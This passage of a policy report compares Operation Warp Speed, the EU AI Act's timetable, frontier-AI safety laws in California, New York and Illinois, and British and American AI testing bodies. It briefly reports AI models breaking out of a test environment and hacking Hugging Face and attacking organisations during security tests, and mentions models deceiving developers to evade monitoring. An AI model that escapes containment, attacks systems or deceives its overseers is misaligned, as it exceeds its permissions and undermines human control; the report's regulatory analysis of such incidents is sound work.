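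Two months of follow-up could not reveal every risk. Pfizer's vaccine caused about 11 severe allergic reactions per million doses. At that rate, the roughly 22,000 people given the vaccine in its trial would be expected to have about 0.5 such reactions in total after two doses each, even if the trial had not excluded people with a history of them. Only wide use could reveal a risk that small, so monitoring had to continue. In April 2021 American health agencies recommended pausing use of Janssen's vaccine after six reports of a rare blood clot.

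The programme relaxed some scientific steps. At least half of the six companies began testing on people before finishing certain animal studies, relying instead on data from earlier vaccines made by the same method. One skipped the search for the smallest effective dose. But all six collected safety data from a small group before starting a large trial.

### Poor records and a contaminated factory

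Telling Congress afterwards works as a check only if the records are good, and these were not. The health department logged $1.55 billion of other transaction agreements as ordinary contracts, and GAO found at least $1.6 billion in total that agencies had not properly labelled. The federal database also listed $7.2 billion as going to Advanced Technology International, a firm that manages consortia for the government. The firm kept about 0.12 per cent for its services and almost all of the money went on to five drug companies, so anyone using the database would have missed the largest recipients.

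GAO also worried about the managing firm's influence. The firm circulated requests for proposals, checked the replies and negotiated general terms, which is close to work that only officials may do. In the six such agreements that GAO reviewed, the Pentagon had not documented how it would handle that risk. The agencies accepted 11 of GAO's 14 recommendations. An outsider would have found it hard to tell if officials had chosen the wrong companies, though none of this shows that they did.

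The worst failure happened at Emergent BioSolutions' factory in Baltimore. On 24 May 2020, nine days after the launch, the government gave the company a $628 million contract to help make vaccines for Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca, although government inspectors had already found serious problems at the factory. *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), by the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, quotes an official analysis from 1 April that found "failure of quality systems". An FDA inspection the same month found untrained staff and weak protection against contamination. On 11 June the FDA told the company it was not ready for commercial production. In July the government added $30 million to the contract, and Emergent began making commercial batches for AstraZeneca.

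By November Emergent had lost seven of those batches to microbes. In February 2021 its employees removed warning labels from suspect containers just before an FDA visit, and in March the company admitted that it had contaminated millions of doses. The government stopped production from April to July and cancelled the contract that November, after paying $330 million. In August 2022 the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis put the total waste at 525 million doses, more than twice as many as all the companies had released in the United States by the end of March 2021.

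The subcommittee's Democratic majority was investigating a Trump administration contract. Emergent called the May report "nothing new" and said it had been open with the FDA and Congress, according to 13News Now. But about 225 million of the wasted doses date from after the Biden administration let the plant restart, so the failure cannot be blamed on one president's haste. Officials also had few alternatives, because other companies were already using most of the country's vaccine factories.

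The inspectors at Baltimore did their jobs, but their findings were not binding. Robert Kadlec, the senior health official responsible for emergency preparedness, said that nobody had told him about the April findings before the award. By contrast, a company could not sell a vaccine without the FDA's agreement. The programme also spread its risk more carefully across vaccines than across factories, since both Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca depended on Emergent. Pfizer made its own vaccine and Moderna used another manufacturer, so the country still had doses to give.

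### Britain's Vaccine Taskforce

Britain gave a similar job to a small team under Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist. According to a witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), the Prime Minister set it three aims on 6 May 2020: to secure vaccines for the UK, to see that vaccines were shared fairly around the world, and to prepare the country for the next pandemic. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines* (2020) reports that by December the government had signed contracts for up to 267 million doses at an expected cost of £2.9 billion. Britain authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 2 December, nine days before the United States.

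The National Audit Office's *The rollout of the COVID-19 vaccination programme in England* (2022) cites an official estimate that vaccination may have prevented as many as 128,000 deaths by September 2021. The third aim, strengthening the country's manufacturing capability, went less well. Covid-19 Bereaved Families for Justice UK's *Closing Submissions For Module 4* (2025) cites evidence from Clive Dix, Bingham's successor, about Britain's lack of vaccine factories, a failed attempt to have GSK make Covid-19 vaccines there, and a planned national manufacturing centre that never succeeded. The families are a party to the inquiry with a case to make, but Dix had run the Taskforce. Hansard for 16 April 2026 shows that manufacturing capability still needed strengthening almost six years after the Prime Minister set the aim.

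The American programme held up better in the short run. The Biden administration dropped the name in January 2021 but kept the partnership, and by April the government had doubled its orders to 1.2 billion doses. The next administration withdrew support for mRNA research. In August 2025 the health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million.

### What carries over to AI

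In 2023 Britain modelled the team that became AISI on the Taskforce, and people who want faster government action on AI often ask for a new Warp Speed. But several conditions that made Warp Speed succeed are missing. Almost everyone in government wanted a vaccine, and even the fight over the two-month wait was about timing. Officials and companies disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is, and a larger budget or a looser contract would not resolve that main dispute.

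Success was also easy to measure. The FDA could tell whether a vaccine worked by comparing infections among vaccinated and unvaccinated volunteers, a method scientists had used for decades. No comparable measure shows that an AI model is safe. Without one, a government cannot write a good purchase guarantee, because it would have to pay for whatever passed its test, even if the test missed the danger.

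The largest difference is that Warp Speed paid companies to do something they wanted to do, so they had little reason to sue. It also didn't require anyone to take the vaccine. When the same health department used a lawful shortcut in 2021 to require vaccination for hospital staff, the dispute reached the Supreme Court within two months. A rule or order that restricts an AI company is much more like that mandate than like Pfizer's contract.

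Operation Warp Speed's method suits anything a government wants to buy, such as better tools for detecting dangerous behaviour in AI agents or for repairing insecure software. Officials could fund several approaches at once and accept that most would fail. Before an emergency, they could also sign general agreements with capable firms, as the Army did in 2016, and find out which department has the contracting staff.

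The two-month wait would be harder to copy for AI. A vaccine does not change while doctors watch the volunteers, and the virus changed slowly enough in 2020 for the results to stay useful. At METR's estimated pace, the length of task that AI models can complete grows by almost half in two months, so developers would have better models ready by the end of such a wait. The FDA's approach to side effects that appear late was to keep monitoring after release and stop if necessary, which works only if someone can still withdraw the product.

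## The EU AI Act and its timetable

The European Union's AI Act is a closer test than Operation Warp Speed of whether a government can regulate AI on time, because it places duties on companies, many of which would prefer not to have them. It applies in all 27 member states. The law includes a timetable, so any delay is easy to measure.

### From the 2021 proposal to staged duties

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. The draft took its approach from product-safety law and sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, set detailed requirements for "high-risk" ones such as choosing job applicants, and left most others alone. The Next Web notes that drafting began before ChatGPT was released. A model that can write poems, computer code and legal letters has no single use, so it did not fit the scheme.

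ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, before the European Parliament and the Council, made up of national ministers, had agreed on the Act's text. In June 2023 the Parliament proposed duties for companies that develop the models behind such products. France, Germany and Italy objected that November and argued for voluntary codes of conduct. The December 2023 compromise kept binding duties but left most of the detail to a code of practice to be written later.

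Every provider of a general-purpose model must now document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of models capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risk of large-scale harm and report serious incidents. These additional duties overlap with those in newer American state laws.

The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, just over three years and three months after it was proposed. Its duties start in stages. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the Act in July 2026 and moved some of the start dates.

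| Duty or power | Date in the 2024 Act | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans, for example on social scoring | 2 February 2025 | No change |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | No change |
| Commission's power to fine providers of those models | 2 August 2026 | No change |
| Telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot or a deepfake | 2 August 2026 | No change |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-made content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on sale |
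| Ban on AI that makes sexual images without consent, or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products, such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

### What can change without a new law

The statute fixes the bans, duties, starting dates and maximum fines. These can change only if the Commission proposes an amending law and the Parliament and the Council agree on the same text. Technical matters can change faster.

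The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold that BIS proposed in 2024. The Commission can change this number through a delegated act, a measure that amends technical parts of a law without reopening the rest. After the Commission consults experts from the national governments and adopts the measure, the Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three. Either can block the measure by objecting, but neither can rewrite it. If both say early that they will not object, it can take effect sooner. The Commission holds this power for five years from August 2024. The power renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council opposes renewal, and either can revoke it at any time.

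The veto period alone can therefore last six months, and drafting takes additional time. At METR's estimated rate, the length of task that AI models can complete would roughly triple in six months. A delegated act is still much quicker than a new law. The Commission can use the same procedure to add uses to the high-risk list, but not to extend the Act to activities it does not already cover.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, based on factors such as its abilities and how many people use it. A developer that kept its training runs just short of 10^25 operations could therefore still face the full duties.

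A panel of independent scientists selected by the Commission can prompt it to act by issuing a "qualified alert" if the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or belongs in the systemic-risk group. An alert needs no veto period, but the panel can only advise. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, may respond by evaluating the model (Christoph 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The Act sets no deadline for a response.

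The code of practice describes how companies can meet their duties on general-purpose models. Independent experts led the drafting, which began in autumn 2024 and involved about a thousand participants. The Act called for the code to be ready by 2 May 2025. The experts delivered it on 10 July, ten weeks late but three weeks before the duties began. The Commission decides whether a code is adequate after hearing from the AI Board, where the member states are represented. Previously, the Commission could also approve a code by a formal legal act. The Omnibus removed that step on the grounds that codes have limited legal effect. This should make codes easier to revise.

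Companies can refuse to sign the code. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign any of it. Companies that do not sign have the same legal duties but can expect more questions from the AI Office.

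Technical standards take the longest. They turn a broad requirement, such as adequate accuracy or human oversight, into something an engineer can check. Two private European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write them through committees that work by consensus, consult the public and vote. The Commission then decides whether to list the standard in the EU's Official Journal. If it does, companies that follow the standard are presumed to comply with the law. The Commission asked for the AI standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act came into force, and set a deadline of the end of April 2025. If standards do not arrive, the Commission can write its own "common specifications".

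### Why the high-risk duties slipped

The Omnibus blames delays in producing standards, common specifications and other guidance, and member states' slowness in setting up the authorities that would enforce the rules.

Without standards, a company can still comply, but it has to work out for itself what each requirement means and hope that the regulator agrees. Large firms can pay lawyers to do this more easily than small ones. The missing national authorities, which member states were supposed to have named by August 2025, could also hold up certification. Outside bodies must certify some high-risk systems before sale, and national authorities have to approve those bodies. A country without an authority could not approve new certifiers, so a company might be unable to get its certificate however good its system was.

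In early July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus and ASML, called for a two-year pause. The Commission publicly refused, but on 19 November it proposed a delay. The law firm Cooley reports that some member states had joined industry in raising concerns about the pace. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* mentions lobbying by American and European technology firms and worries in Washington. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the Commission was not backing down and only wanted standards and guidelines in place before the duties began.

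### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Commission had proposed to tie the new start dates to the readiness of standards, with December 2027 as the latest date for high-risk uses. The Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension. Fixed dates make planning easier, but if the standards are late again, only another amending law can move the dates.

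The Parliament adopted its first amendments on 26 March 2026. According to Mondaq, legislators hoped to reach a deal in late April, but a disagreement over the list of regulated products delayed it. The Parliament approved the final text on 16 June (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and the Council followed on 29 June. The law came into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties would have started. That was 250 days after the proposal, less than half the average time from proposal to final version for the US rules in GAO's sample. The approaching deadline helped, because without a deal companies would have faced duties that the Commission itself considered unworkable.

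The delay also gives companies more time to release systems that may never have to comply. High-risk systems on the market before the new dates are exempt unless their makers significantly change the design, and the Omnibus moved the date for hiring and credit-scoring tools back 16 months. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030.

Machinery will follow its own safety law, which the Commission must update with equivalent AI requirements by August 2028. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough, only to take steps towards it. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole charge of most systems built by the developer of the underlying model, and of AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

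One change made the Act stricter. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X over its Grok tool, after sexually explicit fake images appeared on the platform (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Legislators added a ban on AI systems that produce such images without consent, which began to apply on 2 December. The ban covers general tools as well as purpose-built ones, if their makers could reasonably foresee this result and did not take adequate precautions.

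### The AI Office since August 2026

From 2 August 2026 the AI Office can demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models with access that can include source code, and require changes. In the most serious cases it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers can challenge these fines and orders before the EU's Court of Justice.

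The European Commission says it still prefers "technical compliance dialogues", in which its staff discuss a company's practices without using these powers. The office can settle a case by making a company's promises legally binding, which Christoph compares with EU competition cases.

In July 2026 the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, a Commission official told Soares. The regulation and compliance team had 34 and the AI safety team 38. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, said about 35 people worked on enforcement and wanted them to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. The Commission proposed 38 more posts, but these depend on the EU's 2027 budget. According to Christoph, the think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone. The Omnibus requires that the office receive "adequate resources", but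 leaves the amount to the normal budget process.

The EU AI Office has struggled to hire staff. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, taxed at low rates. The US Tech Force pays its recruits more, and AI companies pay far more. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian news report that draws on Politico, says that the Office's safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. The official appointed in January 2026 had a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience in telecoms policy, but no experience in AI safety.

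The office first used its new powers in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. In the first, the office asked providers about security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. It sent the second to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training content nor taken part in the informal talks. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser.

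In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations during security tests. Virkkunen said in November that the Commission had sent both companies further questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

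KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reported that both replies arrived on 24 November. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the answers. Four months after gaining its powers, the office had not issued any fines.

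### Was the Act too rigid?

Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar, thinks the Act regulates too much and demands too much of high-risk systems. In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she calls the Omnibus changes more cosmetic than real and says Brussels only gave itself more time. The dates give her view some support, since the rules for high-risk uses will start more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them, and legislators set the original deadline before anyone had written the standards.

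The rules for general-purpose models did much better than the high-risk rules. Legislators agreed on them about a year after ChatGPT appeared, and both the duties and the Commission's fining powers started on the planned dates. These rules needed a code that experts could write in less than a year, while the high-risk rules depended on consensus standards and 27 national governments. They were also easier to enforce, with one regulator and far fewer companies to supervise. The code and the delegated acts provide flexibility, but the Act gave much less of it to the high-risk rules, whose timing depended on bodies the Commission did not control.

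The July hacks happened during tests, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the hacks, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The people Bloomberg spoke to suggested getting round the exemption by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the EU's court rejected that argument, a lower computing threshold or a better code would not bring such incidents under the Act, because only legislators can change the exemption.

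### Was it adaptable but short of staff?

On this view, the law is flexible enough, but the Commission lacks the staff to use it. Its roughly 35 enforcement staff cannot closely follow every leading developer, and the Omnibus gave their office more to supervise.

So far, though, the shortage has not made the office noticeably slower than better-staffed parts of the Commission. The safety unit published the code before the duties began, even without a permanent head, and the office sent its first requests within a month of gaining its powers. Christoph compares the office with the team that enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That team had more staff and experience of competition cases, and it opened proceedings against X in December 2023, about four months after the law began to apply to the largest platforms. If the Commission proceeds against OpenAI and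 Anthropic this winter, it will have taken about as long.

Staffing may matter more from now on. Lawyers can write a request for information, but evaluating a model takes engineers who understand it, and the office struggles to hire them. The Commission fined X two years after opening its case. At that pace, it would decide on the July incidents around the end of 2028, when the models involved would probably be long out of use.

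A shortage of skilled people, mainly outside the AI Office, also helps explain the delay to the high-risk rules. National governments had not set up their authorities, and standards committees had to produce many new documents in two years. More staff in Brussels could have written common specifications but could not have set up the national authorities.

### Was the delay a political choice?

The Omnibus followed months of complaints about Europe's competitiveness. Philip Haynes, an emeritus professor of public policy, writes in ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* that the changes reflect a growing political debate about how to balance innovation, business and public protection. The order of events fits his view. The standards had already missed their April 2025 deadline when the Commission refused the pause in July, yet by November it had changed its mind, after further lobbying and objections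 from the US government to European rules on American firms. This does not prove that pressure decided the matter, because the Commission could still have hoped in July that the standards would arrive in time.

The terms of the delay are better evidence. Late standards and missing authorities justified some relief, but legislators had several ways to give it. For general-purpose models, the Act had started the duties in August 2025 and the fines a year later, so that companies could learn to comply before being punished. Legislators could have done the same for high-risk systems, but they postponed the duties themselves and let the exemption for existing systems grow. The same amending law that delayed the high-risk rules also introduced the new ban on sexual images, which came into effect less than a year after the Grok investigation opened. Legislators could act quickly on a harm that almost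 everyone wanted to stop, but they were much less united on how far to regulate the software that companies use to hire people or decide on loans. That disagreement will remain when the new dates arrive.

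## State laws on frontier AI in California, New York and Illinois

American legislators, like European ones, are divided over AI. Congress has not passed a law on the safety of frontier models, but California, New York and Illinois have. Their laws are much shorter than the EU's AI Act and mostly require developers to publish or report information.

### From a veto to three laws

In August 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing very large models that posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm, and required them to be able to shut such models down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security while smaller ones became just as dangerous, and he asked a group of experts for advice.

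Their final report, published in June 2025, emphasised transparency and reporting. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the report encouraged Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, to build those ideas into a new bill, SB 53. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. Technology companies pressed for a weaker law, according to Andrews in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after lawmakers agreed to change it. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* dates the final version to 27 March 2026. That version adopted California's thresholds and moved the law's start date from 90 days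 after enactment to 1 January 2027. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. He complained that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling to, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026).

SB 53 took less than nine months from introduction to signature. Political disagreement caused most of the delay in California and New York, and legislators overcame it by dropping their strongest provisions. The statutes set out the main duties in full, so those duties could begin without an agency first writing a rule. BIS's 2024 reporting proposal, which used the same computing threshold, had failed at the rulemaking stage.

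### What developers must do

The table compares the statutes, using the texts in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
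| Models covered | Training above 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| "Large" developers | Over $500m revenue in the previous year | Same | Same |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | From 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
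| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for later violations | $1m, then $3m for later violations |

Every developer above the computing threshold must report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each new model. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and send the state a quarterly summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally, including models the public cannot yet use. California and Illinois also protect employees who report dangers, but New York's law does not (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

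The laws define a reportable incident narrowly. A "catastrophic risk" is a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Developers must report harm from such a risk, and any loss of control of a model or tampering with its weights that kills or injures somebody. They must also report a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this clearly raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A thief could therefore copy a frontier model's weights without creating a reportable incident, if nobody was hurt.

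The attacks on outside systems that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026 apparently injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage. Under these definitions, the companies would probably have had to report them only if the models had also deceived their developers, however short the reporting deadline.

### Why the laws need few officials

All three states require large developers to write, publish and follow their own safety frameworks, rather than meet a safety standard set by the state. Each framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides whether a model could be dangerous, how it secures unreleased weights and who checks its work. The state's attorney general can sue a developer that does not publish its framework or follow it. Officials do not have to approve anything, and companies can change their methods as the technology changes. A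 company's own engineers and lawyers can write its framework, whereas the EU's high-risk rules had to wait for committees to agree on standards.

The weakness of this arrangement is that companies choose the promises they must keep. A company with a vague framework is harder to sue than one with a strict framework. Developers can also weaken their frameworks later, although they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. California's legislators observed in SB 53 that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. For those companies, the law mainly raises the penalty for abandoning or ignoring one.

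The computing threshold is the part of these laws most likely to go out of date, as developers need less computing to reach the same ability. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by moving work out of the original training run. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, with its first recommendations due by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can change them. The offices in New York and Illinois will recommend changes in annual reports, due from 2028 and 2029 respectively. No state official has the European Commission's power to change the threshold or to designate a model that falls below it.

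New York's law leaves more discretion in other areas. Its office can make regulations and may consider new reporting duties that would help safety and transparency, such as information on what happened after an incident. None of the three laws has a sunset clause.

### Verifiers with a state designation

Unlike California and New York, Illinois requires audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) interprets this as a judgment that companies should not be the only ones reporting on their own safety programmes. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier models, can see unredacted documents and may not have a financial interest in the developer. The developer pays the auditor's fee, which cannot depend on the result, and must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor checks whether the company did what the law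 and its own framework require, so a company could pass even if its framework requires little.

Under SB 813, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, a California agency will designate "independent verification organizations", auditors that have shown they can assess the risks of an AI system. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish the criteria, the application procedure and the grounds for removing a designation. It must consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts, and revise the criteria as the technology changes. A companion law creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

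Hiring one of these organisations is voluntary, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, which traces the scheme to the governor's expert panel. The incentive is mild. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, a court can consider that the system was audited under the state's standards, but the audit does not settle the case. Illinois may create more of the demand, since its compulsory audits begin on the day California's criteria are due. The first Illinois auditors may therefore have to start without California's list to draw on.

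Designation lets a state use experts it could not afford to employ, and makes it easier to replace those who do poor work. But the agency still needs staff who can tell good auditors from bad ones, and the designated firms will depend on fees from the companies they assess. SB 813 directs the agency to consider whether an applicant can manage such conflicts of interest.

### Can the states use what they receive?

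Caroline Siegel Singh (2026), writing for the Federation of American Scientists in *“Going Back to Cali” for AI Governance Lessons*, thinks that states can regulate AI more nimbly than Washington because they pass laws faster, can run pilot schemes and can correct mistakes sooner. Siegel Singh also warns that most states lack the technical staff to carry out the laws they pass. In 2023 California ordered its Department of Technology to list every high-risk automated system that state agencies used. The department polled officials with two emails and reported that there were none, although the state's unemployment agency was using an algorithm to score how likely applicants were to be committing fraud. The department must now advise the legislature on how to define a frontier model.

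New York gave the job of administering its law to a new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) inside its financial regulator. Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee in September 2026, just over three months before the law takes effect, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. Staff from the financial regulator were already working on the law, and more were due to join. New York and Illinois charge large developers the cost of administering their laws, so these offices should depend less on the annual budget than the EU AI Office does.

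Few companies pass both thresholds, so the states will not have much to read, but they will need technical skill to judge it. A company's account of how its model might evade control is hard to assess without the ability to test the model, and outside researchers cannot do this for the state because the quarterly summaries are confidential. New York will have help from a centre at Binghamton University, which has $55 million in funding and is to review the frameworks with DIGIT and evaluate models itself, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Siegel Singh suggests that states recruit some of the technologists who have left the federal government.

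### Information without a power to stop a release

A developer can publish its report on a new model on the day of release, so officials may learn about a danger only when everyone else does. The three laws give them no power to hold the model back. They can seek a fine afterwards, but a $1 million fine is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue, far below the EU's maximum. New York and Illinois do forbid large developers to operate a frontier model without registering, but the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

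One argument for reporting laws is that a false statement about catastrophic risk is itself a violation, so the reports commit the company to an account that employees, journalists and courts can later check. The state also learns from the quarterly summaries about models still in internal use, when there may be time to object in private or alert the federal government. A more practical argument is that California's SB 1047, which included a power to stop dangerous releases, was vetoed, and legislators may find it easier to strengthen an existing reporting law. According to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026), Hochul is considering "kill switches" that could isolate or shut down a model that is out of control. That would revive part of SB 1047.

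Evidence about how the laws work in practice will arrive slowly, partly because the duties in New York and Illinois have not begun. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law, and its first anonymised summary is not due until 2027. This secrecy protects companies' security and may encourage them to report more, but it also makes it hard for the public to find out whether officials acted on a warning. In each state, only the attorney general can sue for the fines. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that New York's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November.

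### The dispute over federal preemption

Federal law overrides, or preempts, state law where they conflict or where Congress chooses to take over a subject. The Trump administration and leading Republicans were already asking for a pause on state AI rules when Newsom signed SB 53, according to Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025). On 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard" for AI. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the order's warning against "50 discordant State" standards.

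The order cannot repeal a state law. To block one, agencies would have to persuade a court that a federal statute or the Constitution already forbids it, which is harder while Congress has not legislated on the subject. Congress could override state laws with a single act. According to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026), a draft bill that Anthropic privately gave to lawmakers would have overridden state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting. The draft leaked, and Anthropic has since promised to rewrite parts of it.

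The case for a single law is that developers sell the same model in every state, and each new statute adds forms, deadlines and legal advice. California applied the same reasoning to its cities and counties, which SB 53 bars from adding their own rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers. But the three state laws already use the same thresholds and define catastrophic risk in almost the same words. A company that reports within 72 hours and undergoes the Illinois audit would meet most of the requirements in California and New York.

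Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency. They regard the state laws as patches that assume a capable regulator which does not exist, but allow that any one of them may be better than nothing. All three laws let a developer meet the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal standard that the state has recognised, though Illinois will recognise one only if it also requires independent audits. If Congress overrode the state laws without imposing similar duties, it would remove the requirements for frameworks and incident reports, and could end the Illinois audits before the first one starts.

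## The British and American government bodies that test AI models

Some national governments test AI models themselves, whereas American states mostly rely on companies' reports about them. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, is part of the government's technology department. Its American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is a unit of the Commerce Department and has had three names since 2023. Most of the leading AI companies are American, yet CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Neither body can order a company to hand over a model.

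### How Britain built its institute

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The taskforce copied several features of the Vaccine Taskforce. Its money was reserved for this work, so it did not have to compete with the department's other programmes for funding. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, came from outside government and reported directly to the Prime Minister and the technology secretary. Sunak relaunched the taskforce as a permanent institute that November, at a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The change took about six months and needed no act of Parliament, because the institute would have no power over anyone.

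AISI's staff are civil servants, but few machine-learning researchers would work for an ordinary civil service salary, so the institute adds a technical allowance. Its 2025 adverts for the most senior research grade offered £145,000, made up of about £69,000 in ordinary salary and a £76,000 allowance. The government could therefore more than double a specialist's pay without changing the scales for everyone else. AI companies pay much more, but a researcher at AISI can study unreleased models from several rival companies. By 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had worked at OpenAI.

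AISI's researchers also have priority access to the government's research computers, including Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has more than 5,000 Nvidia chips. Tests of closed models can run on the developer's computers, but researchers need their own computers to run and retrain models whose weights are public.

AISI's current budget is about £66 million a year, and the government awarded it £240 million in 2025 to cover several years, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is almost two years' spending at the current rate. The increase pleased the technology industry. Its trade body had asked for it, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026). AISI cannot stop companies releasing a model, and they might have been less keen on the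 increase if it could.

Labour kept AISI after replacing the Conservatives in July 2024, though in February 2025 it changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name and said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

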